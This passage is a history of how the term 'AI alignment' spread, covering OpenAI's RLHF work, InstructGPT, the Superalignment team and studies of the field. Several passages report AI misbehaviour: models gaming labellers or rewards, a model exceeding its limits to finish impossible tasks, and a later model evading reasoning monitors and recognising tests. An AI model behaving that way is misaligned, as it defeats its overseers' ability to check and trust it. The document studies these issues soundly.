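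The participant accepted much of this but still found it odd to call an AI aligned if it desperately wanted to murder everyone and couldn't get away with it. Someone answered that many political alliances are like that. The comparison is fair, since the word can be used this way, but it also shows the risk of doing so. Allies of convenience watch each other for changes in strength, while a person who hears only that an AI is "aligned" may not think to ask what it would do if its limits failed.

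## How OpenAI turned alignment into the training of language models

In 2016 and 2017, the researchers who later ran alignment work at OpenAI wrote about accidents, safety and human preferences, and did not yet call their work alignment. By January 2022, the company was using "alignment" for the training that made its language model GPT-3 follow instructions. In 2026, it advertised a new model as its best-aligned yet, based on test results.

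### Two early papers that did without the word

In June 2016, a month after Yudkowsky's Stanford talk on "AI Alignment", six researchers published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), a list of safety problems for people who build machine-learning systems. Three of the researchers worked at Google Brain, and the others included Christiano, then at Berkeley, and John Schulman of OpenAI. The paper was about "accidents", meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that results from poor design.

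"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" uses the running example of a robot that cleans an office. The robot might knock over a vase to finish sooner. If its reward depends on seeing no mess, it might disable its own vision. It can't ask a person about every object it finds, so it might throw away a phone along with the sweet wrappers. While trying out ways to mop, it might put a wet mop in an electrical socket. If it was trained on factory floors, it might use chemicals that damage an office.

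MIRI would have counted most of this as alignment, but the word appears nowhere in the paper, not even in the references. Amodei and colleagues knew MIRI's work, which they placed in a "futurist community" and called more philosophical than their own. They also thought that talk of superintelligence could make the discussion of accidents needlessly speculative. They gave no reason for not using "alignment". They may have avoided it because of its association with MIRI and superintelligence, or they may just have found "safety" clearer.

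OpenAI's main technique grew out of one of their suggestions, that designers could train a second model to predict human judgement when it is too expensive to ask for at every step. A year later, Christiano, Leike and colleagues from OpenAI and DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, made this work on hard tasks in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017).

Their system shows a person two video clips of an agent's behaviour, each a second or two long, and the person picks the better one. A neural network learns to assign rewards that would explain those choices. If R₁ and R₂ are the total rewards it assigns to the two clips, it predicts the person's choice with this rule:

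P(clip 1 preferred) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

Equal totals give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives about 73% and a lead of 2 about 88%. The gap between two players' chess ratings similarly predicts how often one will beat the other. Training adjusts the network until its predictions fit the person's answers. Meanwhile, the agent learns to maximise the predicted reward through ordinary reinforcement learning, and the person then compares clips of its new behaviour.

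The researchers used 900 comparisons, made in less than an hour, to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a task for which they did not know how to write a reward function. On eight standard robotics tasks, an agent trained with 700 comparisons nearly matched one that had access to the true reward. Atari games were harder, and in Q*bert the agent never got past the first level with human feedback. The timing of the feedback also mattered. When the researchers collected it all at the start, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and kept up the same rally indefinitely.

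Christiano and colleagues never use the word "alignment" in the main text of the paper. They come closest in the introduction, which mentions recent concerns about "misalignment between our values and the objectives of our RL systems" (RL is reinforcement learning) and cites Bostrom, Russell and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. They also describe their method as a special case of the game that Russell's group at Berkeley had defined the year before, one in which the human can communicate only by stating preferences. The technique that OpenAI later made almost synonymous with alignment therefore had a documented link to Russell's version of the problem from the start.

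### From games to text

Christiano worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and led its language model alignment team. The 2016 paper cites his blog under its old name, "AI Control", and he says he switched to "alignment" in 2017. The June 2017 paper doesn't use the word, which is consistent with his account but doesn't show which month he switched.

The team next applied the method to writing. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) argued that reward learning had to work on language because people often use it to express complex information about their values. About 5,000 comparisons were enough to make a model continue a passage in a cheerful or physically descriptive style. Training models to summarise took 60,000, and the resulting models copied whole sentences from the source. Human labellers rated those summaries very highly. The researchers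 suspected that the models were exploiting the labellers' reliance on simple rules of thumb, presumably because it is easy to check that a copied sentence is accurate.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) describes the procedure in nearly its final form, applied to Reddit posts. People choose the better of two summaries, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning trains the summariser to score well with the reward model. This procedure is now called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

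OpenAI later classified all this as alignment research. Its *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (January 2022) cited the 2017 paper first among the alignment research that the company had "been pursuing for several years". Like MIRI's similar description of its own past work, this describes the subject matter fairly but doesn't show when people began using the word "alignment".

### An able model that did not follow instructions

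GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, gave the company a practical reason to care about the alignment problem. OpenAI had trained the model to predict the next word of text from the internet. In the process, it learned to translate, summarise and answer questions, among other things, but it did so only when the text it was continuing called for it.

In *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, the AI researcher David Krueger gives the example of prompting GPT-3 with a list of English fruit names and their French translations. If the list ends with "Apple" and an arrow, GPT-3 will probably add "Pomme", because that is the most likely continuation. Plain requests often failed, however. In one test, researchers asked GPT-3 in French for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece, and it produced three more requests for stories. This was a reasonable prediction, because one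 writing exercise often follows another on the internet, but it didn't fulfill the request.

People could attribute such a failure in a less capable system to lack of skill, but GPT-3 had the skill, and a clever enough prompt would bring it out. OpenAI said its remedy, extra training, "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had. It argued that this training could have taught the model little that was new, since it used less than 2% of the computing power and data of the original training. In Krueger's account, this persuaded many AI researchers that getting a model to do what people want is a separate problem from making it more capable. Some of them had previously thought it silly to discuss what an AI wants.

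OpenAI also sold access to GPT-3 through an API, an interface that let other companies' programs send the model text and receive its output. A model that answers a request for a story with more requests is hard to sell, so for the first time the people who worked on alignment and the people who worked on products both needed a model that followed instructions.

### How OpenAI trained InstructGPT

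OpenAI called the improved models InstructGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) explained how the team made them and described the work as a joint project of "the OpenAI Alignment team". Christiano was a co-author, although he had already left OpenAI to found his own research organisation. The team hired about 40 contractors as labellers, choosing them partly for how well they spotted harmful text.

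The training begins with demonstrations. Labellers received about 13,000 prompts, some from customers and some written by labellers, and wrote the answers they wanted a model to give. The researchers then trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. This alone makes the model behave much more like an assistant, but good demonstrations are slow to write, and a model doesn't learn from imitation which of two passable answers is better.

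Labellers then ranked four to nine of the model's answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. Ranking is efficient because four ranked answers give 6 pairwise comparisons and nine give 36. The researchers used these comparisons to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a score. The scores follow the same rule as in the 2017 system, with answers in place of video clips, so if one answer scores 1 point higher than another, labellers should prefer it about 73% of the time.

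Reinforcement learning comes last. The model answers a customer's prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Ouyang and colleagues did not simply maximise the score, because a model that does so can drift into strange text that happens to please the reward model. Their full objective is:

E[ r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) ] + γ E[ log π(z) ]

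Here x is a prompt, y the answer, r the reward model's score, π the model in training and π₀ the model that had learned only from demonstrations. The term with β penalizes π for moving away from π₀. If π makes an answer about 2.7 times as likely as π₀ does, the logarithm is 1 and the penalty is β. In the last term, z is a passage from GPT-3's original training text, and γ controls how much π is rewarded for still predicting such passages well.

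The researchers added that last term to reduce what they called an "alignment tax". Without it, InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on several standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. Adding the term removed most of the loss. The researchers worried about the loss because developers may prefer an unaligned model if aligning it makes it worse at useful work.

### What the labellers and the tests found

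Labellers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network, to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. Human feedback had therefore improved the answers more than making the model a hundred times larger had. When both models had 175 billion parameters, labellers chose InstructGPT about 85% of the time. They still chose it 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompts began with an introduction chosen to improve its answers, which two of the researchers had each spent an hour looking for.

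Training the largest InstructGPT also took little computing, about 65 petaflop/s-days against 3,640 for GPT-3. (A petaflop/s-day is a day's work for a machine that does a thousand trillion operations a second.) Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' tasks, spending more on alignment was better value than training a bigger model, an argument nobody had been able to make for research on shutdown buttons.

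InstructGPT also improved on truthfulness, though less dramatically. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tend to elicit common falsehoods, it gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. In tasks restricted to a given text, such as summarising, it made up information in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

When prompted to be respectful, InstructGPT produced about 25% less toxic text (rude, hateful or abusive language) than GPT-3. Without that instruction it had no advantage, and when prompted to be toxic, its output was much more toxic than GPT-3's. It also did no better than GPT-3 on two tests of social bias. These results suggest that the training had mostly made the model more likely to follow instructions, which improves its behaviour only if the instructions are good. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that perhaps the greatest limitation of their models was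 that they usually followed instructions even when this could cause harm.

The training also led InstructGPT to hedge unnecessarily. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it replied that there was no clear answer but that some experts thought it might help the brain come out of its altered state. The researchers had told the labellers to reward humility about uncertain matters, and they suspected that the reward model had learned from this to favour hedging in general.

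### Whose preferences InstructGPT follows

Ouyang and colleagues openly stated that they had aligned their model to the preferences of a specific group of people, mostly their labellers and themselves, "rather than any broader notion of 'human values'". The labellers were mostly English-speaking people in the United States or Southeast Asia whom OpenAI had hired through two contracting firms. The researchers wrote the labellers' instructions and settled difficult cases in a shared chat room, so their own opinions also shaped the data.

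Customers also influenced the training by choosing what to ask. They were not typical of the public, since OpenAI had admitted them from a waiting list that began with its employees' contacts. Their interests also did not always match those of the people who used their products. For example, a company may want a model that keeps people on its platform for as long as possible, which those people may not want. The labellers saw only the prompt, usually from a stranger, and guessed what the writer had meant.

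Even within this small group, two labellers agreed on which answer was better only about 73% of the time, and the researchers asked only one person to judge most comparisons. A second group of labellers, who had produced none of the training data, liked InstructGPT about as much as the first group did. This is some evidence that the model had learned more than the tastes of 40 people, but it is weak evidence about anyone else's preferences because both groups came from the same contracting firms.

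Yudkowsky had tried to answer whose wishes count by proposing coherent extrapolated volition, which would cover all of humanity. OpenAI's position was more modest, but it described a system that existed. OpenAI left the question open and described the sample of people whose preferences it had used. Ouyang and colleagues thought it impossible to train a system aligned to everyone's preferences at once, and suggested that different groups might eventually have their own models.

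During training, the researchers told labellers to put helpfulness to the user first, even if the request was harmful. In the final evaluations, they told labellers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, "since this is what we really care about". They left training for those priorities to later work.

### From trying to doing

Ouyang and colleagues called the definition of alignment "a vague and confusing topic." They wanted a model that acts as its user intends. For practical purposes, they counted a model as aligned if it was helpful, honest and harmless, a definition they took from researchers at Anthropic.

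This sounds like Christiano's definition, but it leaves out the word "trying". Christiano counts his well-meaning but mistaken apple buyer as aligned. InstructGPT's labellers would have marked down such a mistake, because they could judge the answer but not the motive. A model with a hidden aim of its own would have got a perfect score if it always gave the answers that labellers liked best.

The researchers noticed this difficulty with honesty. Judging a model's honesty requires comparing what it says with what it believes, and they couldn't tell what it believed because the model "is a big black box". They instead measured truthfulness, which requires only comparing the model's statements with the facts. A model that repeats a falsehood out of ignorance scores worse on this measure, though by Christiano's standard ignorance is not a failure of alignment.

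Krueger describes the same change among AI researchers in general, saying that "alignment" had meant getting an AI system to want to do what we want, but researchers began to use it for getting language models to do what we want. The press took up this wider sense on the day of OpenAI's announcement, when Kahn (2022), in *OpenAI says its making progress on “The Alignment Problem”*, told readers of the business magazine Fortune that the problem was making sure an AI system does what humans want. This was probably the first definition many of them had seen.

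### What OpenAI expected of its method

OpenAI did not present InstructGPT as a solution to the problem that had worried Bostrom and MIRI. In August 2022, *Our approach to alignment research* stated the company's goal to make artificial general intelligence (AGI) "aligned with human values and follow human intent", but conceded that nobody knew a solution that would keep working as systems improved. OpenAI did not expect RLHF to be enough. The company wrote that aligning the models it sold was much easier than aligning AGI, because those models were no smarter than people and people could easily check most of their tasks.

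RLHF works only if human judges can tell good answers from bad ones, and they may not be able to when the answer is a scientific paper or a large computer program. A model might then learn to tell its judges what they want to hear. OpenAI planned to train other models to help the judges. It had already trained one to criticize summaries, and people who read the criticisms found 50% more flaws. In the longer run, the company wanted to build an AI that could do alignment research faster and better than people, who would then mainly check its work.

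OpenAI itself listed several objections to this plan. An assistant's subtle errors might spread through everything it helped to judge. The least capable model that could usefully do alignment research might already be dangerous. The hardest parts of the problem might be unrelated to the training signal, which the company was working on. OpenAI also admitted that it invested too little in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. The last two points would cover most of a MIRI critic's disagreement with the plan.

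### Superalignment

On 5 July 2023, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) gave a separate name to the harder problem of ensuring that "AI systems much smarter than humans follow human intent". Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, would lead a new team to solve it within four years. Leike gave the deadline as mid-2027 in *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), an interview on Filan's podcast AXRP.

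The definition is the same as InstructGPT's, but applied to a more powerful machine. OpenAI's reasons for worry were the same as those in the older literature. It warned that superintelligence could lead to human extinction and that nobody knew how to stop such a system "from going rogue". It also said that its existing techniques would not scale to superintelligence, because they depend on human supervision. OpenAI would continue separate work to make current products such as ChatGPT safer.

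The prefix suggests how much the meaning of "alignment" had changed. In 2014 MIRI's agenda was about aligning superintelligence, and the word "alignment" was enough to convey that. By 2023 a company that wanted to talk about the same thing had to distinguish it from the alignment it was already doing for customers. According to Shapira's *OpenAI Wants to Harness AI. It Should Pause Instead*, one member of the new team preferred a blunter name, "notkilleveryoneism".

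The new team planned to build an automated researcher of roughly human ability, then use a great deal of computing power to have it work on the rest of the alignment problem. The team would check the automated researcher by searching for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble inside the model. It would also deliberately train some misaligned models to see whether its methods caught them. OpenAI added in a footnote that a solution had to include evidence and arguments that convinced other researchers.

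For this, the company promised 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date", spread over four years. Shapira and others described this as 20% of OpenAI's computing resources, which is a bigger promise, because a fifth of what the company had in July 2023 would be a shrinking share of the total as it bought more.

Half a dozen people familiar with the Superalignment team's work told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI never allocated the promised computing power. In May 2024, ten months after announcing the team, OpenAI disbanded it and Leike resigned. The Blaze's *OpenAI created the 'Superalignment' team to help keep 'superintelligent' AI safe*, which relies on reporting by TechCrunch, links the departures to the missing resources.

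The team, whose only task was the original problem, lasted less than a quarter of the time that OpenAI had allowed for solving it. The company continued to train and test its models after the team ended, and still called this work alignment. Christiano returned in September 2026 as a member of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit side of the organisation, and of its Safety and Security Committee.

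### Alignment as a set of test results

In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and called it "the world's most intelligent and aligned model", according to Transformer, a publication about AI. The phrase implies that a model can be more or less aligned. Supporting that claim requires measuring alignment, and OpenAI supplied several measurements.

One of the tests grew out of an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The test gives a model a very difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond the limits set for it in order to succeed. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, did so in 48% of cases when it ran without the usual safeguards. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra never did, and the company told customers they could therefore delegate work to it with more confidence.

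This test is closer to MIRI's concerns than anything in the InstructGPT paper. It measures whether an AI that can act on its own will break rules to reach its goal, whereas the older tests measured whether people liked an answer. It is also narrow, because a result of 0% applies to other situations only so far as they resemble the ones tested.

But the same release reported that Astra could sometimes evade monitoring when testers instructed it to. OpenAI checks its models partly by having monitors read the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts. OpenAI stressed that the evidence of evasion came mostly from such deliberate tests, and that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall. Transformer highlighted another finding, that Astra was remarkably aware of being tested, so it may behave well in order to pass.

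OpenAI's system card for Astra, which sets out the model's risks and test results, also covered everyday work. OpenAI reported that Astra behaved more responsibly than its predecessor when browsing the web and in workplace settings, was harder to trick with instructions planted in what it read, and was less likely to take destructive actions. Like the Hugging Face test, these results show what the model did in particular tasks but not why. OpenAI also said that it was monitoring its models broadly for misaligned behaviour, including those its own staff used, and that this took substantial computing power.

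### A testable problem or an easier one

OpenAI's approach arguably made alignment research more concrete. Ouyang and colleagues pointed out that earlier work had consisted mostly of theory (they cited a 2015 paper led by Soares) or of experiments in small artificial settings. Theorists could disagree for years about whether an idea would work, but researchers with a real model and real customers found out within weeks, and some of the results were unexpected. They learned that alignment could reduce some of a model's abilities, that most of this loss was avoidable, and that the instructions given to labellers could make a model hedge habitually. Because they had to hire labellers, they also had to say whose preferences they were using.

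Defenders can add that the practical work was never meant to replace the rest of alignment research. RLHF is a component of several proposals for aligning more capable systems, and the researchers who developed it wrote about its limits from the beginning. Ouyang and colleagues anticipated the complaint that they had merely tuned a product. They wrote that their purpose was to learn how to align general-purpose systems, whereas companies often train models on human data to suit a particular use.

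The opposing case rests largely on OpenAI's own statements. Success with products is limited evidence of progress on the original problem if products are much easier to align than machines smarter than their judges, and if the method used for products is known not to carry over to such machines. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their approach did not directly address problems that arise only with superhuman systems. Yudkowsky feared that training would produce a machine that could do a task without having the task as its goal, which labellers cannot detect if they see only the machine's answers.

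Both cases are sound within their limits, but they concern different things. OpenAI made part of the problem testable, namely whether a model does what people ask in situations that people can judge. A high score on that part doesn't measure the whole problem, though a phrase like "most aligned model" makes it easy to assume that it does. Models that recognise tests make this mistake more serious, because even the score on the testable part is then reliable only if the model behaves the same way when it doesn't detect a test. The Superalignment team had planned to address this by deliberately training misaligned models. A company's tests reliably catching such models, including those that recognise tests, would be better evidence about the original problem than another failure rate of zero.

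## Whether today's usage descends from MIRI, from academia or from OpenAI

Most people who write about "AI alignment" today took no part in the discussions of 2014, so they learned the word from someone else. On one account, nearly all of them got it from MIRI, directly or indirectly. On another, Russell, his co-authors at Berkeley and the academics who followed them were the more important source. On a third, the word is popular today because of the training of language models, and most users picked it up from that work. These accounts can all be partly right, since a word can originate with one group and become common through another.

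### The argument for MIRI

The researcher known as davidad made the fullest case for MIRI in a LessWrong discussion, *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety*. The person who started it had seen only people from the forum's own circles call "AI alignment" the preferred term, and asked whether anyone else did. davidad replied that researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind and Berkeley used it too, but that nearly every current use was "memetically downstream of MIRI, at least partially", meaning that MIRI was somewhere in almost every chain of people who had passed the term on.

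davidad traced the phrase to Russell's comment on Edge in November 2014. In his account, Bensinger picked it up from there, Yudkowsky adopted it in 2015 and Christiano used it in 2016. davidad knew of Shapiro and Shachter's 2002 paper but thought it had never caught on. He also thought Russell had used "alignment" too inconsistently to keep it in use.

The first links in the chain are slightly wrong, because MIRI had adopted the word by the end of 2014, possibly before Russell's comment appeared. Correcting them puts MIRI closer to the start, which supports davidad's conclusion.

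A bigger difficulty is that the phrase "at least partially" makes the claim true even if MIRI's contribution was small. Suppose every user learned the word from two people, each of whom had learned it from two others, and so on for five steps. Each user would then have 32 original sources. If a tenth of all the original sources were at MIRI, the chance that none of a user's 32 was there is 0.9³², or about 3%, so about 97% of users would have got the word partly from MIRI. Real chains overlap, which lowers the figure. The same calculation would also work for Russell. It would be more informative to know how many people would use the word today if MIRI had never adopted it.

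### From Christiano's blog to a bestselling phrase

davidad dated the renaming of Christiano's blog, from "AI Control" to "AI Alignment", to some time between 2016 and 2018. Christiano's own recollection narrows this to 2017, when he says Bensinger suggested the term to him by email. If he remembers correctly, a MIRI employee persuaded the future head of OpenAI's language model alignment team to change his vocabulary. Nobody has reported a more direct link between the two organisations. Christiano had already used "AI alignment" in 2016, however, so the emails can explain only why he made it his main term.

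In davidad's view, the term "really took off" when Rohin Shah chose it for his Alignment Newsletter, a weekly summary of new research. Shah sent the first issue on 9 April 2018 to himself and one test reader. A year later he had 889 subscribers, far more than there were researchers in the field. Of 25 subscribers he looked up at random, six were researchers with no obvious public interest in existential risk. The term was therefore reaching outsiders, although Shah could not work out why they had subscribed.

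davidad counts the newsletter as part of MIRI's influence, but Shah was a doctoral student at Russell's Berkeley centre, CHAI. According to CHAI's *Rohin Shah Professionalizes the Alignment Newsletter* (2019), the centre "incubated" the newsletter during 2018. Shah also disagreed with Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's general approach to AI safety, and thought this disagreement was the most prominent idea that his newsletter kept repeating. He could have taken the word from MIRI, from Russell or from Christiano, whose work he followed. The newsletter's title fits all three.

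MIRI's connection with the Alignment Forum is much clearer. The site replaced the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum, which MIRI had built and maintained. MIRI's *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum* (2018) says the institute helped the new site's developers, the team behind LessWrong, import the old posts. EA Forum's *AI Alignment Forum* dates the beta to 10 July 2018 and the official launch to 29 October, so davidad's date of July refers to the beta.

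The developers adopted the broader name because they wanted the forum to include more than MIRI's kind of research. *Announcing AlignmentForum.org Beta* describes agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealised agents and MIRI's specialty, as only one approach to alignment. The forum launched with between 50 and 100 members from MIRI, DeepMind, OpenAI and CHAI. They disagreed about methods and, as Christiano's arguments with MIRI show, about definitions, but from then on they posted under one label.

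davidad also reports that Wikipedia's editors changed "motivation control" to "alignment" in April 2020. The older wording resembles "motivation selection", Bostrom's term for shaping a system's goals, so the encyclopedia seems to have moved from Bostrom's vocabulary to that of the forum. Wikipedia's editors are supposed to follow published sources, which makes the change better evidence that the word had already spread than that Wikipedia spread it. Wikipedia keeps dated copies of every version of its articles, so anyone could confirm the month and see what the editor cited.

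Brian Christian's book *The Alignment Problem* came out in October 2020, fifteen months before OpenAI announced InstructGPT. It introduced the phrase to general readers who had never heard of the newsletter or the forum. Its subtitle, *Machine Learning and Human Values*, is closer to Russell's description of the problem than to MIRI's, since MIRI had dropped "value" from the name.

These steps make it unlikely that OpenAI was the original source. By the end of 2020, a newsletter, a forum, an encyclopedia entry and a popular book already used the word "alignment", and OpenAI had not yet sold a model described as aligned.

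### DeepMind and Anthropic

DeepMind researchers were using "alignment" by November 2018, when Jan Leike and colleagues published a paper on the "agent alignment problem". Leike's 2017 paper with Christiano, on training agents from human preferences, had not used the word in its main text. Christiano changed his own vocabulary between the two papers, so he may have passed the word to Leike. By 2021 DeepMind had published a paper on the alignment of language agents, and Leike had moved to OpenAI, where his title was "alignment team lead", according to davidad.

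Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Before working at OpenAI, two of the founders, Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, had helped write the 2016 list of safety problems, which did not use the word "alignment". In December 2021, Amanda Askell and colleagues at Anthropic used the word in the title of a paper on a general-purpose language assistant.

Anthropic is therefore the best example of OpenAI passing on the term. Anthropic also influenced OpenAI, whose InstructGPT team took its working definition of alignment from Anthropic's researchers. But Christiano had either brought the term to OpenAI or adopted it soon after he arrived, and he says MIRI suggested it. davidad accordingly treats OpenAI and DeepMind as part of MIRI's "watershed". His metaphor fits these two companies and Anthropic better than it fits the thousands of people who later read their papers.

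### A track at a mainstream conference

AAAI (2025) invited papers for a special track on AI alignment at its January 2026 conference in Singapore, and this call set Liberman thinking about the word. AAAI had issued a nearly identical call for its previous conference, in Philadelphia. The resulting volume of the proceedings, published in April 2025 (AAAI, 2025), has 586 pages, and the 2026 volume has more than 880.

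The track is good evidence for an academic line of descent. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who, with Russell and others, defined value alignment as a game in 2016, co-chaired it in both years. "Value alignment and reward modeling" is the first of its eight suggested topics. The organisers also wanted AI systems' goals and actions to be "aligned with human values", which is almost Russell's wording on Edge.

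But the organisers also drew on other vocabularies. Two of the five chairs in the first year worked at Anthropic. "Superintelligence" is both a topic and a keyword, and "scalable oversight", which means supervising systems that are too capable or do too much for people to check every step, was one of the problems in the 2016 list by Amodei and colleagues. MIRI's "corrigibility" is also a keyword, misspelt "corribility" in both years, evidently because the organisers of the second track copied the list from the first.

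Many of the accepted papers in the AAAI (2026) volume are about language models, including studies of how to train them on preferences, why they refuse requests and how attackers get around their safeguards. A few seem remote from anything Russell or MIRI meant by the term, such as a benchmark for writing essays in Chinese and a measure of how realistic three-dimensional shapes look. Some researchers may have called their work "alignment" mainly because that was the name of the track.

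### The language-model account

The number of researchers who train language models on human preferences has grown greatly. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a 2026 LessWrong post based on a hand-built data set, counts 25 preprints on RLHF in 2021 and 1,777 in 2025. davidad was writing between October 2020 and May 2024, when Leike left OpenAI, so he could not have taken all of this growth into account.

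The same post documents a decline in the kind of work MIRI did. Its main table lists 323 events, such as grants, papers and the founding of organisations, from 2005 to June 2026. "Foundations and strategy", which includes agent foundations, makes up 67% of the events up to 2013 but only 6% of those from 2024 onwards. The first figure is based on only nine events, six of them in this category. The compiler also warns that the counts partly reflect how thoroughly each period was searched. Individual entries need checking too, since the post dates MIRI's founding to 2005, five years late.

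The compiler counted papers on a technique without checking whether they called it "alignment". The post attributes the growth of RLHF to its shift from a safety topic to standard practice. If that is right, many of the 1,777 papers may not use the word in the relevant sense.

Dönmez and Falenska (2026), in *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment*, looked more directly at people who do use it. They began with 37,260 abstracts from 2022 to 2025 in the ACL Anthology, the main archive of research on language technology. They kept the 1,089 that contained at least two of seven keywords, then removed clusters on unrelated subjects, which left 790. Three annotators read the titles and abstracts and judged that 497 papers were about alignment. This one archive had accumulated at least five times as many alignment papers in under four years as the Alignment Forum had members when it opened.

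Dönmez and Falenska then studied the 281 of these papers that dealt with both text and socially desirable behaviour. In 75 of them, alignment meant optimising a model for preferences, usually several at once, with people's ratings used as a proxy for the underlying values. When the annotators recorded what each paper was trying to align a model to do, they most often used the label "underspecified". People who learn "alignment" as the name of a training method have little need for MIRI's, Russell's or Christiano's definition.

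This supports the language-model account, with some reservations. The keywords included "reinforcement", "feedback" and "preferences", so the search was more likely to find papers on RLHF. An archive of language research was also bound to contain mostly language-model papers. And an author who leaves the goal out of an abstract may define it later in the paper.

The evidence suggests that until about 2018 specialists acquired the word mainly from MIRI and its correspondents, and that Russell's centre was more involved than davidad allows. It also suggests that so many people use the word now because of language-model research. OpenAI was the most prominent in calling that research "alignment", but its staff already used the word.

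### What studies of the field can show

Several researchers have studied the field systematically, though none set out to trace the word. In *Researching Alignment Research*, Kirchner and colleagues (2022) collected texts on alignment from different media and used a computer to group them by similarity of content. They settled on five clusters: agent alignment, alignment foundations, tool alignment, AI governance and value alignment. They regarded alignment foundations, the cluster closest to MIRI's work, as the field's historical origin. Tool alignment covered systems such as language models.

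Their result shows that by 2022, before ChatGPT, distinct kinds of research were already growing side by side. It is weaker evidence about where today's usage came from, because the researchers chose texts that already counted as alignment research. They could not see who had adopted the word from outside or who had studied the same problems without it. Their own definition of the field, ensuring that AI "benefits humans", is close to MIRI's broad one, which suggests that OpenAI's narrower use had not replaced it everywhere.

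In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) examined who writes papers with whom to find out how separate AI safety researchers, who worry about loss of control and extreme risks, are from AI ethics researchers, who study present harms such as biased decisions. They used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 papers on either subject from 102,329 papers at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They classed 2,874 as pure safety, 2,959 as pure ethics and 609 as mixed.

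They then built a network of the 4,564 authors who had at least two papers. In it, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within safety or within ethics. For collaborations involving a safety researcher the figure was 73.5%, and for those involving an ethics researcher it was 68.2%. It may seem odd that the overall figure is higher than both, but each collaboration across the divide counts against both groups and only once in the total. For every such collaboration there are about 2.77 within safety and 2.14 within ethics:

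(2.77 + 2.14) / (2.77 + 2.14 + 1) ≈ 83.1%

The sum leaves no room for a separate group of mixed authors, although Roytburg and Miller classify 51% of the network's authors as mixed. They must have left those authors out of the calculation or assigned them to a side. Either choice matters, because people who publish on both subjects are the most likely to carry a word from one to the other.

Roytburg and Miller also found that the best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the two communities. Most of that concentration comes from the shape of the network, since the figure was still 52.9% when they shuffled the labels "safety" and "ethics" at random. Their other measure of distance is better evidence of a divide. Within five steps, 16.9% of pairs of safety and ethics researchers were connected, compared with 21.5% after shuffling.

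If the word travelled mainly through co-authors, it should have reached ethics researchers slowly. But Roytburg and Miller's study begins in 2020, after the newsletter and the forum had already spread the term, and it excludes preprints and forum posts, where much of the early discussion took place. They chose co-authorship over citations because they wanted to measure active collaboration, and they acknowledge that it misses influence through reading, which is another way researchers can learn a word.

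Citations would show some of that reading, but only what authors chose to acknowledge. Few people cite a source for a common word, and some cite the wrong one, as when the 2018 paper on Russell's games cited Bostrom for "value alignment". Under AAAI's rules, reviewers also judged submissions to the alignment track partly on whether authors placed their work within the existing alignment literature, so a researcher who learned the word from OpenAI might add older references to satisfy a reviewer.

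When people move between organisations, as Christiano did when he joined OpenAI and Leike did when he left DeepMind, they have the opportunity to pass a word on. The evidence that they did so is stronger when a change of wording follows the move, as it did in Leike's papers. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed et al., 2024) describes how such contacts arise. It examines four activities that hold the AI safety community together: web forums and career advice, forecasting, research, and prize competitions. It introduces the subject with an imagined computer science student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence* and online forums, takes a job building language models and keeps reading the forums in her spare time.

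A student like that would bring the forums' vocabulary into a company even if the company had no formal link to MIRI. This makes davidad's account more plausible, since Ahmed and colleagues found that members of the community had spread through industry, universities and policy organisations. But the student is hypothetical, and the researchers deliberately left other communities out of their detailed analysis. They can show that this route existed, but not how much it spread the vocabulary compared with Russell's academic readers. A talk announced by Princeton CITP, the university's centre for technology policy, mentioned a further project by Ahmed and her colleagues on how alignment specialists work, which might be better suited to studying their vocabulary.

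Interviews can recover conversations that left no document, but only if the interviewer asks about them. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) summarises 17 interviews, conducted between March 2023 and February 2024, about the risks of AI and how to reduce them. The interviewer asked participants to give their own view of the world rather than defer to other people's opinions. This suits a survey of beliefs but discourages people from mentioning whom they learned from. An interviewer studying the term would ask where each person first met it, what they had called their work before and who else was using it. The answers would still need checking, since Yudkowsky confidently misremembered coining "corrigible".

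### How to test the accounts against dated texts

A researcher could compare the three accounts by finding when each author first used the word "alignment". The researcher would need to search papers, preprints, blog and forum posts, newsletters, job advertisements and company web pages from about 2010 to the present, using dated versions of texts that changed after publication, such as MIRI's 2014 agenda. They would discard sentences about aligning genes, wheels or business strategies, and record whether each author wrote "value alignment", "AI alignment" or something else, how the author defined the term and what they had called the subject before.

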